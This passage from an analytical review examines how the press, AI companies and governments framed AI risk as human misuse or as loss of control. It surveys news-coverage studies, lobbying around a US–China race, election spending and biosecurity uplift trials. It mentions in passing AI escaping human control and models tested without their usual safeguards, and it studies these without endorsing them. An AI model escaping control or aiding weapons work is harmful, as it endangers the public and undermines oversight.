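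That increase started from a low level. The researchers found only 231 mentions of loss of control in 30 years, an average of fewer than eight a year. Because many of the fears were rare, they counted a paragraph even if only one of the three readers had marked it. When they checked this rule on another fear, military uses of AI, about a fifth of the labels were wrong. But they found a similar rise in Reddit posts between 2010 and 2015, so the trend was probably not limited to one newspaper.

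The study's list of categories included loss of control, illustrated with Skynet, the computer network that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films. It had no category for criminals or for governments that spy on their citizens. The closest category, "military applications", covered killer drones whether or not anyone had ordered them to kill. The study can therefore show that fear of losing control grew, but not whether it grew faster than fear of the people who use AI.

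Another study has the opposite gap, because it had no category for stories about an uncontrollable machine. *Setting the AI Agenda* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2024) reports that Dennis Nguyen searched coverage from 2010 to 2022 for four kinds of risk: cybercrime and cyberwar, false information, surveillance, and biased data. Nguyen found an explicit mention of risk in 47% of articles centred on AI.

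### Warnings after ChatGPT

*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) compared news coverage of AI in the six months before and the six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The researchers collected 5,846 articles from 18 of the most visited free news sites in the United States, Britain and India. The monthly average rose from 132 articles to 842. They used software to label the kind of situation each sentence about AI described, such as somebody making a statement or giving a warning. Linguists call these situations frames, but they are patterns within single sentences, much smaller than a framing of AI danger.

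The share of the "Warning" frame roughly tripled. The software applies this label based on words like "warn", whatever the warning is about. One of the team's examples is a question about why artists were warning against AI-generated images. Two people independently read 400 sentences that mentioned danger, half from each period, to identify what the danger was. AI was the source of the danger in about a third of the earlier sentences and about two-thirds of the later ones.

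Ryazanov and colleagues attribute the change to specific abuses, such as more sophisticated email fraud, and to unspecified threats, which roughly doubled to about 30% of the sentences. A writer who just calls AI dangerous blames neither people nor the system, much like the signers of the 2023 statement on extinction. The method therefore cannot separate misuse from loss of control, although the human readers did find clear examples of misuse.

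### Misuse and system failures

Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, came closest to counting the two framings. They collected English-language online articles published in six countries between January 2022 and October 2024. They used GPT-4o to list the harms in each article and sort them into seven categories from the MIT AI Risk Repository, which merges 56 earlier classifications of AI risk. GPT-4o's choices closely matched the researchers' own on a sample of 300 harms. They found 12,385 articles that described at least one harm, and an article could count in several categories.

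| Category of harm | Share of US articles | Share of UK articles |
|---|---|---|
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | 37.4% | 36.8% |
| Malicious actors and misuse | 31.1% | 38.0% |
| Discrimination and toxic content | 20.2% | 21.2% |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | 20.1% | 18.9% |
| Misinformation | 19.5% | 18.4% |
| Privacy and security | 14.4% | 15.4% |
| Human-computer interaction | 9.2% | 10.9% |

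Misuse got more coverage than system failures, by about three to two in the United States and two to one in Britain. The gap between the two framings may well have been wider, because the system category includes not only systems that pursue their own goals but also ordinary unreliability and decisions nobody can explain. The misuse category includes students who cheat with chatbots but leaves out the concentration of power in a few companies, which counts as socioeconomic harm. Passive loss of control, in which people gradually hand decisions over to AI, belongs to the smallest category, human-computer interaction.

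The team also compared American outlets by political leaning. Misuse appeared in 43.1% of articles from outlets on the right and 36.2% of those from outlets on the left, and less often in outlets nearer the centre. Right-wing outlets wrote about officials who would use AI to push a leftist agenda or remove conservative opinions from the internet. Left-wing outlets wrote about AI that spread extremist content and baseless claims of voter fraud, and very few of their articles were about terrorists seeking advice on biological weapons. These fears are wielder-centric, but the wielder is a political opponent at home rather than China or a terrorist.

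Coverage of system failures also differed by political leaning. Outlets on the left wrote mostly about unreliable chatbots with weak safeguards, while those on the right wrote about extinction and loss of control over human civilisation. The 20.1% figure includes both kinds of story.

*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), a second study by the same team, better isolates the fear of AI systems themselves. It covers 16,312 articles from 27 countries, but it uses the same news database and period as the first study, so it isn't an independent check. Its "existential" category combines extinction, misalignment and loss of control. Risks in this category appeared in 7.24% of articles, with a somewhat higher share in right-wing outlets (9.1%) than in left-wing ones (6.8%).

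But this study has no single category for misuse. It puts political deception under societal risks, faked evidence under legal risks, and instructions for chemical or biological weapons under content safety. GPT-4o also matched the human labels less well than in the six-country study. The researchers reported only six of their 12 categories because GPT-4o had missed too many cases in the other six, which included a category on structure and power.

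### Did jobs, bias and fraud take most of the space?

The news covered everyday harms much more than loss of control. In the 27-country sample, economic harm appeared in 25.3% of articles, privacy problems in 13.6% and discrimination in 13.0%, all well above the share for the existential category. The political use of AI for deception and manipulation appeared in 18.5%.

The news did, however, widely use the wielder-centric framing in its everyday form. People often list fraud and faked video with jobs and bias as present harms, but fraud is also misuse, because somebody commits it on purpose. In the British sample, misuse was the largest category, just ahead of socioeconomic harm. The published shares don't show how often the news used the version found in security documents, which concerns hostile states and weapons of mass destruction, because they combine those dangers with scams and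 propaganda.

Alarming coverage of AI may also reflect the press's general negativity more than anything specific to AI. In *The Many Morals of AI*, Piper and Pearman (2026) examined 12,924 articles from 12 English-language news organisations in North America, China, India and the Middle East. About 8,900 were about AI, and the rest served as a comparison. Language models wrote a one-sentence moral for each story. North American stories about AI received cautionary morals more often than those from elsewhere, but North American news was more negative in general. A North American article had a 33.1% chance of being negative if it was about AI and a 40.8% chance if it was not.

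After Piper and Pearman adjusted for this general gloom, the gap in cautionary morals between North America and the other regions shrank from 15.1 percentage points to 5.0. Their "caution" category covers risk, ethics, regulation and harm of every kind, so it does not distinguish between the two framings.

### A tool or a coworker

Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026), in *Method, Mind, and Morality*, looked for the debates behind the coverage by analysing 371,312 newspaper articles and about 1.39 million posts by verified Twitter accounts, and by conducting 57 interviews with AI professionals in 2021 and 2023. The three main disputes they found were whether experts design AI's abilities or the abilities emerge from data and computing power, whether AI is a tool or more like a coworker, and whether to speed up its development or slow it down.

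The dispute about tools and coworkers bears most closely on who or what is dangerous. An interviewee called Paul described an AI ethics committee at a large international organisation that broke up without agreeing on any standard. Some members had wanted to treat AI as a moral agent, but Paul thought the bad guy was "Not the AI, but the person who gave the order". Raymond, another interviewee, also feared malicious people, but wanted an AI clever enough to refuse their orders. So someone can think the danger comes from the people who wield AI and still want AI to be more than a tool.

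We cannot tell from the study which danger received more space. Its topics are clusters of words that appear in similar contexts, and one cluster, labelled "X-risk Campaigns", includes both "doomsday" and "autonomous_weapons". Coverage of a machine that escapes its makers can therefore fall under the same topic as coverage of a weapon that an army chooses to use.

### What a direct count would need

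Coders could count the framings directly by applying the rule from the first section to each article and recording the source of harm and the remedy separately. They would need to distinguish misalignment from ordinary breakdowns, and hostile states and weapons from scams and cheating at school. They would also need to label mixed and unspecified dangers, and to note which danger an article covered in more detail when it mentioned both. At least two people would have to code a sample independently, even if a language model coded the rest.

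Paywalls also limited the samples. Ryazanov and colleagues left out *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post* because of them, and in the six-country study, Allaham and colleagues could retrieve only 17.5% of the articles they had identified, partly for the same reason. None of these samples runs past October 2024, so they cannot show how coverage changed after Trump returned to office or after the safety institutes changed their names. A test of displacement would have to follow the same outlets from about 2019 to 2026.

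### Do stories about extinction distract readers?

Critics of the system-centric framing often argue that talk of extinction distracts from harms that AI already causes. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three experiments between February and June 2024. There were 10,800 participants, 1,500 of them British and the rest American. Some read five headlines and their opening lines about catastrophic risks from AI, others read about its present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. All then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were, or how much they would matter.

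Headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. In the second experiment, people who had read these headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference just short of statistical significance after correction for the number of tests. The larger third experiment did not reproduce this result. Its participants thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than a catastrophe, and more likely to do so, whichever headlines they had read.

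The results are good evidence against the simplest version of the complaint, but reading five headlines once is very different from reading the news for years. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the results also don't settle whether talk of extinction affects institutional agendas, funding or regulation. The experiments didn't compare misuse with loss of control either. Their "immediate" harms included both biased systems and deliberate misuse, such as deepfake pornography. They also didn't test whether stories about terrorists and spies make readers less worried about uncontrollable AI.

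Messages about present harms may also win more public support. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues tested messages on 1,063 people and concluded that concern rises when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health. They argue that campaigns centred on extinction have not produced lasting mobilisation. They work for advocacy and communications groups, so they have a practical interest in finding a message that works.

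### Did coverage lead policy or follow it?

Media researchers found long ago that news coverage influences which issues people think about more than which opinions they hold. The 2016 *WIRED* interview fits this finding well, since the interviewer raised the fear of runaway AI but Obama was more worried about hostile people.

The United States imposed its chip controls in October 2022, before coverage of AI rose sharply. In the six months before ChatGPT, the 18 sites in the study by Ryazanov and colleagues each published an average of about seven AI articles per month. Specialist and subscription newspapers may have covered chips much more closely, but mass coverage of AI can hardly have pushed the government into its most important policy of the period on who controls AI.

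The increase in coverage of existential risk came before the Bletchley summit of November 2023. In March that year, four months after ChatGPT's release, the Future of Life Institute used an open letter to ask developers to stop work on the largest models for six months. Bruinsma and colleagues report that much media attention then turned to long-term risks and extinction. According to *Big bang, low bar*, the White House and Downing Street were discussing existential risk before the summit. The press was divided over the idea. *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday", and *The Washington Post* published a dismissive article a week later.

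Coverage therefore preceded the summit, but scientists and campaigners had supplied the warning, and journalists and politicians were both reacting to ChatGPT. The press probably helped carry the warning to governments rather than starting it. Evidence from Sweden is consistent with this. Bruinsma and colleagues found 74 newspaper opinion pieces about AI published between 2000 and October 2023, of which academics wrote 31 and politicians 14. These counts don't show who influenced whom, and the researchers classified risks as short-term or long-term rather than as misuse or loss of control.

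*The Causal Link between News Framing and Legislation* (2018) found that the volume of news on a subject helps to predict later federal legislation. It used a Granger test, which checks whether past values of one series improve forecasts of another. Researchers could apply the same test to AI if they had monthly counts of each framing in the news, in hearings and in bills. Even then, an event like the release of ChatGPT could make coverage seem to cause legislation simply because journalists react faster than legislators.

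## Who promoted each framing, and what did they stand to gain?

Critics often explain the rise of the wielder-centric framing by pointing to who profits from it. If the main danger is that China will hold the most powerful AI, American AI companies become part of national defence, and a rule that slows them can look like help for the enemy. Other critics explain the system-centric framing similarly, because saying that a company's product might end the world implies that the product is very powerful. Such interests are easy to find, since many people who speak about AI policy work in the industry or take money from somebody with a stake in it. It is harder to show that an interest changed what someone said, and harder still to show that what they said changed policy.

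Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* (2026) gives a detailed account of who promoted the race argument. The author discloses an interest too, because Transformer's main funder, Coefficient Giving, also funds the journalism centre where the author is a resident. Under its earlier name, Open Philanthropy, it funded several of the organisations in the story. Much of the article comes from an academic paper that the author wrote with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, and two others. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites that paper as *When the chips are down* and dates it to April 2026.

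### From a Chinese plan to an American argument

In 2017 China's State Council published a plan for China to lead the world in AI by 2030, with an AI industry worth $150 billion. *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) quotes the plan's call to "firmly seize the strategic initiative" in international competition over AI. The plan also listed a lack of high-end chips among the country's weaknesses, five years before the United States restricted their sale to China.

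Transformer traces American fears of losing an AI race to this plan. Some people soon found the fear useful. Transformer cites a *New Yorker* report that Sam Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project", and asked for billions of dollars in public money so that OpenAI could keep up. One official later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch". That is one official's opinion, but most claims about the motives behind the race argument aren't backed by anyone who heard the pitch.

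Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, used a version of the argument before the Senate in April 2018, during the scandal over Cambridge Analytica's use of Facebook data. Senator Orrin Hatch had asked what kinds of regulation would not help. According to VentureBeat, Zuckerberg said that companies should obtain special consent for features such as face recognition, but that Americans still had to be able to innovate, "or else we're going to fall behind Chinese competitors". He was accepting one rule while arguing against stricter ones, and Facebook had an obvious interest in the answer. VentureBeat still thought his assessment reasonable, noting that SenseTime, a Chinese face recognition company, had raised $600 million a few days earlier.

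Opponents of regulation could invoke an arms race with China against almost any rule. The AI Now Institute's examples include a proposed federal data protection law, a 2022 package of antitrust reforms and a broad AI accountability bill, none of which was mainly about weapons or AI escaping human control.

Defence companies used the framing to ask for contracts rather than freedom from rules. In 2019 Palmer Luckey, founder of the arms company Anduril, called for an American AI programme modelled on the nuclear arms race, as The Intercept (2019) reported. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. Scale won a $249 million deal with the Defense Department in 2022, and the department's budget request for AI rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. These sums show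 what the companies had to gain, but the lobbying may not have caused the increase, because Schmidt and Work's commission had also asked for much more military spending on AI. Transformer points out, however, that the commission was itself full of industry insiders.

### Three essays from 2024

Transformer reported that after ChatGPT's release, some of Biden's officials came to believe that AGI was close, would arrive suddenly, and would give whoever built it first a lasting advantage. Anyone who believes all three will see a rival's lead as a permanent defeat. Three people who worked or had worked at leading AI companies published versions of this idea in 2024.

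Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, published in June, predicted that the Chinese Communist Party would recognise the importance of AGI and warned that "the free world's very survival is at stake". He wanted the United States to build a trillion dollars' worth of computing and energy capacity. The essay also has a chapter on controlling systems cleverer than people, so he did not see beating China as the only problem. Shortly afterwards he started a hedge fund named after the essay. It invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres, and Transformer says it manages over $1.5 billion. The fund gives him a financial interest in the build-out he recommended, but he published the forecast before he opened the fund, and people who sincerely expect a boom also invest in it.

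The following month Altman wrote in *The Washington Post* that control of AI was the "urgent question of our time". He was asking which countries would control it. As Ma (2024), in *Sam Altman issues call to arms*, summarised the piece, the choice was between a democratic AI led by the United States and its allies and an authoritarian one that others would use to extend their power. Altman made four requests:

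- strong security, so that an American-led coalition keeps its lead
- far more infrastructure, from data centres to power plants
- a "commercial diplomacy policy" with rules on exports and foreign investment
- new bodies to set global norms for developing and deploying AI

OpenAI would gain most directly from the infrastructure. Only the norms could have dealt with a system that its makers could not control. Altman also wrote, "There is no third option." That leaves out the outcome he had warned about in his 2015 blog post, a superhuman machine that neither democrats nor autocrats control.

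In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set out an "entente" strategy, which he credited to a draft from the research organisation RAND. A coalition of democracies would scale up AI quickly while keeping advanced chips from its rivals. It would then offer authoritarian countries a share of the economic benefits if they became liberal democracies, and confront the rest with superior military power. Anthropic buys computing power and does not sell chips to China, so export controls do it little harm and may hold back Chinese competitors. Amodei had already asked for a secure chip supply in his Senate testimony in July 2023, which makes it less likely that he was following political fashion. It doesn't rule out self-interest, because Anthropic had the same interest in controls then.

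### The same argument for opposite policies

Biden's government concluded that China must not get the chips. It tightened the 2022 export controls in 2023 and again in 2024, which made AI development in China costlier and less certain, according to *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026). Officials may have cared even more about China than their documents suggest. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Axios reporters, who wrote in January 2025 that every background conversation with Biden's "high command" had come back to China "regardless of what was said in public". This matters for comparing the two framings because most of the evidence is public texts, and those from Biden's term gave unusual weight to risk and regulation.

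On 20 January 2025, the day Trump took office and revoked Biden's executive order on AI, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that could reason through problems step by step. David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, said that R1 showed how competitive the race was and that the president had been right to rescind an order that "hamstrung American AI companies". On 21 January, Wang bought a full-page advertisement in *The Washington Post* telling the new president that "America Must Win the AI War". R1 could be used to argue for different policies. A supporter of export controls could treat it as proof that China was close enough to need stronger ones. Phenomenal World (2025), a political economy publication, argued that the controls were at least as likely to have spurred Chinese innovation as to have contained it.

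OpenAI sent the White House its comments on the planned AI Action Plan. Transformer counted more than 30 mentions of China in the comments, including at least one in every policy proposal. OpenAI cited the need to beat China as a reason to build data centres faster, to use more AI in government and to let companies train models on copyrighted work. The copyright request is the hardest to explain as a security measure, and it would have been worth a great deal to OpenAI.

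Trump's advisers also changed what it meant to win. Sriram Krishnan, one of them, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong", though recent progress has made that judgement look premature. If nobody is about to build AGI, keeping chips from China matters less, and the United States can win by selling its technology as widely as possible. Sacks said that winning meant "the world runs on the American technology stack". Nvidia agreed and called export controls misguided. The stricter definition of winning survived in Congress. According to AEI, a conservative think tank, John Moolenaar told an April 2026 hearing on Chinese theft of American AI that keeping a "decisive lead" was essential.

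| Promoter | Request made in the name of competition with China | Likely gain |
|---|---|---|
| Meta, formerly Facebook | Room to develop face recognition (2018); no patchwork of state AI laws (2025) | Fewer limits on its products |
| Scale AI and Palantir | More military use of AI | Defence contracts |
| Anthropic | Tighter controls on chip exports | Weaker Chinese competitors |
| Nvidia | Freer exports of American chips | Sales abroad |
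| OpenAI | Data centres, government adoption, looser copyright rules | Capacity, customers and training data |

The last column is an inference from each company's business, but it closely matches the policies each company supported. Anthropic and Nvidia cite the same rival in support of opposite rules, and each prefers the rule that suits its business, so the race argument alone cannot have determined what either company asked for. The table is weaker evidence of bad faith, because people's beliefs may also lead them to choose one business over another. Anthropic's founders, for example, left OpenAI because its pace alarmed them.

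### Campaigns and elections

Marc Andreessen, a founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, wrote in an essay against AI safety regulation that "the single greatest risk of AI is China wins global dominance". In 2024 his firm paid for a website urging Californians to oppose SB 1047 because it would "let China take the lead on AI". The American Edge Project, an advocacy group that Meta funds, ran television and Facebook advertisements the following year about protecting America's competitive edge.

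By then the fight had moved to Congress, where Republicans proposed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) quotes a trade association leader who called the moratorium "important in the race against China" and advertisements with the message that "we can't let China get the upper hand". The Senate nevertheless removed the moratorium from a budget bill by 99 votes to 1 in July 2025.

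In August 2025 Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Andreessen Horowitz launched Leading the Future, a super PAC, which may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it does not coordinate with candidates. The group raised over $100 million to back candidates who favoured AI and to oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority". *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) described its more immediate aims as blocking state rules on AI and punishing the lawmakers who promote them. A rival network, Public First, supported regulation.

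The clearest target was Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's RAISE Act, who was running for Congress. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) analysed the campaign finance records for The Intercept. According to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which reports Sledge's figures, the two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, including $21.3 million to support or oppose Bores. He lost in June, but said the spending had "really served to elevate the issue of AI". Leading the Future also sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, and a watchdog group says this broke disclosure rules.

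The networks then mostly stayed out of close contests, which had received only 5% of their direct spending by late October. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reported that most of the Republicans the networks backed had lost. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, counted $250 million in spending by AI and cryptocurrency super PACs and found that most of the money spent in competitive races went to losers. Public First called the result a crushing blow to the industry's campaign against regulation, though it had an interest in saying so. None of these totals shows how much of the advertising mentioned China, or AI at all, so they are a better measure of the industry's effort to shape Congress than of its promotion of the wielder-centric framing.

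### Who promoted the fear of losing control?

Wiener, Turing and Good warned about machines long before there were AI companies to promote. Professors who warn about extinction today have more to gain, since they may receive attention, research grants and invitations to testify. But Bengio's warning also casts doubt on his own life's work, because he helped create the methods he now warns about. Altman wrote his 2015 blog post before OpenAI was announced that December, but he was one of its founders.

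Since then philanthropy has paid for much of the advocacy. The largest funder in Transformer's account is Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, which is backed by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It funded the Horizon Fellowship, which placed AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks during Biden's presidency. Open Philanthropy also once gave OpenAI $30 million, and its founder joined Anthropic's staff in 2025. City Journal, a conservative magazine, describes a well-funded network of activists who turned speculation about extinction into an agenda of licences and limits on computing power. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, O'Sullivan makes a similar complaint from the left. He says the idea spread because effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, gave it money and access to power, rather than because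 experts agreed it was urgent.

The grants and placements are on record, but their effect is mostly inferred. Transformer names no bill or vote that a Horizon fellow changed. The evidence of influence is stronger for SB 1047, which the California legislature passed. The bill covered both misuse and loss of control. The Center for AI Safety, an advocacy group that warned of extinction, helped draft it, according to a review of 81 academic papers on existential risk by Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026).

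Open Philanthropy also funded RAND and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre focused on AI and national security, so its money did not support the system-centric side alone. Transformer cites a *WIRED* investigation that traced the key work on the 2022 chip controls to several people who had overlapped at CSET and the White House science office. One of them, Jason Matheny, had researched existential risk at Bostrom's institute in Oxford and had worked at Schmidt's commission. People from the field that feared uncontrollable AI therefore helped make the government's most important policy about who controls it. They may have thought that limiting chips would reduce both dangers. Or, as the AI Now Institute suggests, the belief that AI is immensely powerful may have encouraged the idea that China must not have it.

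Bareis and colleagues also accuse prominent advocates of "strategic opportunism", but the people they name are odd choices. They say that ties between Andreessen, the investor Peter Thiel and Vance helped bring the existential risk agenda into American policy. Yet Andreessen campaigned against that agenda, and Vance went to Paris to talk about opportunity instead of safety. Fear of technology and enthusiasm for it can both attract billionaires, but they are separate agendas.

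### Does talk of extinction help AI companies?

The charge has two parts, the first being that talk of catastrophe makes the product look more impressive. O'Sullivan argues that ordinary business measures seem irrelevant if a company is building humanity's last invention, which helps to justify enormous valuations for companies without steady profits. AI Now thinks warnings of catastrophe have much the same effect as promises of AGI, because both present flawed systems as all-powerful and worthy of investment. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments slightly support this, since headlines about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe. Nobody has shown that such headlines make investors pay more. The description of the systems as weak is also less convincing now than when it was made, as is City Journal's claim that progress was slowing.

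The second part of the argument is that extinction talk leads to rules that suit large companies. In *How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray*, O'Shaughnessy (2023) pointed out that small businesses and open-source developers would find it hard to obtain a licence for training advanced models. He also thought Altman had used speculation about future systems to avoid awkward questions at the May 2023 hearing. Altman said his proposed licences were "not for what these models are capable of today" and, according to O'Shaughnessy, brushed off questions about privacy and copyright. The voluntary commitments the White House negotiated that summer likewise applied only to models more powerful than any then available.

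But at the same hearing, Altman did not object when Blumenthal turned Altman's old warning about the end of humanity into a question about jobs. He passed up his best opportunity to promote fear of extinction, which suggests that he had not come to do so.

The companies' later actions are a better test. If fear of loss of control served them mainly by producing rules that only the largest companies could afford, they should have welcomed SB 1047, which applied to developers of the largest models. Several campaigned against it instead, and by 2025 Altman was no longer asking the Senate for a licensing agency. A critic could reply that companies support regulation in general but oppose it once there is a specific bill. That may be true, but then the same interest explains both support for a rule and opposition to it, so we can't learn much about either from it.

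Some advocates also ask for policies that no AI company could want. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares a text from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest groups to warn of extinction, with Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* and a statement by critics of AI's present harms. MIRI wants governments to halt the development of superhuman AI or regulate it strictly. A halt would remove the main business of every company that builds frontier models. Andreessen, by contrast, thinks more technology can solve any material problem. The comparison covers only one text from each camp, but it shows that warnings of extinction can conflict with commercial interests.

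### If the motive is real, is the claim false?

Who gained from a framing doesn't show whether it was right, since a company may profit from a true warning and a disinterested scientist may be wrong. There is also evidence that many people on both sides meant what they said. Biden's officials talked about China even more in private than in public, which would be strange if the concern were only for show. Transformer allows that some promoters of the race are "true believers with legitimate concerns". Graylin, who criticizes the strategy in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, also thinks it reflects genuine concerns. Others see the word "China" as a tool. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, told Transformer it was an open secret in Washington that attaching "China" to anything could get it done.

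It is also uncertain whether senators learned the argument from industry. Leach found that several took it up after industry witnesses had set it out, which suggests influence, but politicians of both parties had their own reasons to worry about China. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) records that at the May 2025 hearing, the Republican Ted Cruz said America had to beat China and the Democrat Maria Cantwell said "we want to win against China".

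The race argument depends on what China is doing. China certainly wants to lead in AI, as it said in 2017, but it is much less clear that it is racing to build AGI. Its main national strategy, the AI+ Initiative, does not mention AGI and concentrates on spreading AI through industry, and Transformer found no concerted effort by the government to centralise computing power. Chan, a Brookings researcher, told the House China committee that China was "pursuing a different approach to AI", though some of its companies also talk about AGI. Ó hÉigeartaigh goes further in a paper of his own, quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*. He writes that the story of the two countries racing to dominate the world began as "a fiction" and in important ways still is one, and that many of its promoters stand to benefit directly. He thinks the real race to AGI is between companies, most of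 them American. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026) disagrees and sees two barely controlled races, one between a handful of companies and one between the superpowers.

They could both be right about different years, because believing that a race has begun can start one. *An AI race for strategic advantage* (Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2018) warned that the rhetoric might encourage developers to cut corners on safety and make conflict more likely. British experts argued in essays, described in Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging* (June 2026), that the framing is powerful because it can be self-fulfilling. If American leaders announce a race for dominance, Chinese leaders have a reason to join one, whatever they had planned. Samm Sacks was in Shanghai when the AI Action Plan came out, and a Chinese participant at a meeting there said that its opening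 line, about a race for global dominance, had made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails.

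## Was misuse easier to demonstrate and to govern than loss of control?

Misuse may have received more attention than loss of control for reasons unrelated to lobbying. Researchers can test whether a chatbot helps an amateur in a laboratory. Security agencies already have powers to act against enemies, and a legislator can picture a terrorist more easily than a disobedient machine. A company can also close a criminal's account without slowing its own work. These explanations are all plausible, but some fit the record much better than others.

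### How an uplift study works

An uplift study measures how much a model adds to what people could do without it. Researchers recruit people, usually novices, and give them all the same task. One group may use the model, while the other has only ordinary tools such as a search engine. If the group with the model does better by more than chance would explain, the difference is the uplift. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) points out that whether this gain is good or bad depends on who benefits and to what end. The method therefore suits the wielder-centric framing. It assumes that some people want to do harm and tests only whether a model would make them better at it.

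Researchers can't ask volunteers to make a weapon, and according to Bengio and colleagues, even publishing the results of such a study might break national security laws or the treaties on biological and chemical weapons. Researchers therefore often use harmless tasks that require similar skills.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public laboratory trial of this kind, which ran from June to August 2025. The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with little laboratory experience. Participants worked alone over 39 four-hour sessions on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. They received goals but no instructions. The researchers randomly assigned 76 participants to use only the internet and 77 to also use the best models from Anthropic, Google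 DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous questions.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. More of the AI group succeeded at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), though this fell just short of statistical significance, and the AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.62. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Over the eight weeks, people without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them, while people with AI became less convinced that it had.

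Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, went back to the participants' chats and notebooks and found that bad advice from the models was part of the reason for the result. Some readers had taken the result as proof that laboratory work depends on know-how that people acquire only by practice. In one task, people had to choose the right pieces of DNA before joining them together. The original analysis counted 56 of the 60 people in the AI group who ordered materials as having chosen correctly, but many of them had also ordered wrong pieces. The notebooks showed that 27 of the 60 used the wrong pieces and four more used the wrong method. Of the 29 who got both right, 12 (41%) succeeded. The models of 2026 no longer make several of the same mistakes, so a repeat of the trial today might well find more uplift.

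Studies done on computers have found much larger effects. In Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate on biology problems as novices with only the internet. They also beat experts on three of the four problem sets for which the researchers had expert scores. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) warns against comparing written tests directly with laboratory trials. These two studies illustrate the problem, since citing only one of them could make the danger look either large or negligible.

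### Did the evidence come before the policy?

Governments mostly put misuse first before there was evidence to support doing so, which suggests that evidence doesn't explain their choice. In one of the earliest controlled studies, which used models available in summer 2023, RAND had teams plan biological attacks with or without a language model and found no significant difference in how viable their plans were. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes that study and reports a larger one that Amazon ran. Non-experts planned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks, and specialists graded the plans without knowing who had used a model. The researchers confirmed a material benefit from AI only for radiological attacks.

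Officials saw people misusing AI as a greater danger than the machines themselves long before anyone ran uplift studies. Obama took this view in 2016, and Biden's order of October 2023 listed weapons among AI's serious risks. Uplift studies can't have created this view, but they probably helped it last by giving safety institutes and companies something definite to measure.

Companies also acted against misuse without waiting for proof of the danger. In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all released models with extra safeguards against biological and chemical misuse. Bengio and colleagues report that Anthropic had found no definitive evidence that Claude Opus 4 had reached the company's threshold for concern, but could not rule out that more testing would find some. OpenAI called its own step precautionary for much the same reason.

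Some of the tests that inform these decisions are very small. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial in which 20 people planned how to reconstruct a dangerous virus, some with a new model, Beam, and others with a rival model, Kimi K3. The people using Beam scored lower, but one participant earned about 85% of the Kimi group's points, and the difference was not statistically significant. The developer still used the result as one input in judging the risk of releasing Beam.

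The evidence of misuse is strongest for cyberattacks and fraud because it comes from real crimes. In November 2025 one developer reported that an attacker had used its models to automate 80–90% of the effort in an intrusion. Investigators have also confirmed the use of AI in phishing and faked video. Researchers don't need to run experiments to show that people misuse AI, although investigators can rarely tell how many of these attacks would have happened without it.

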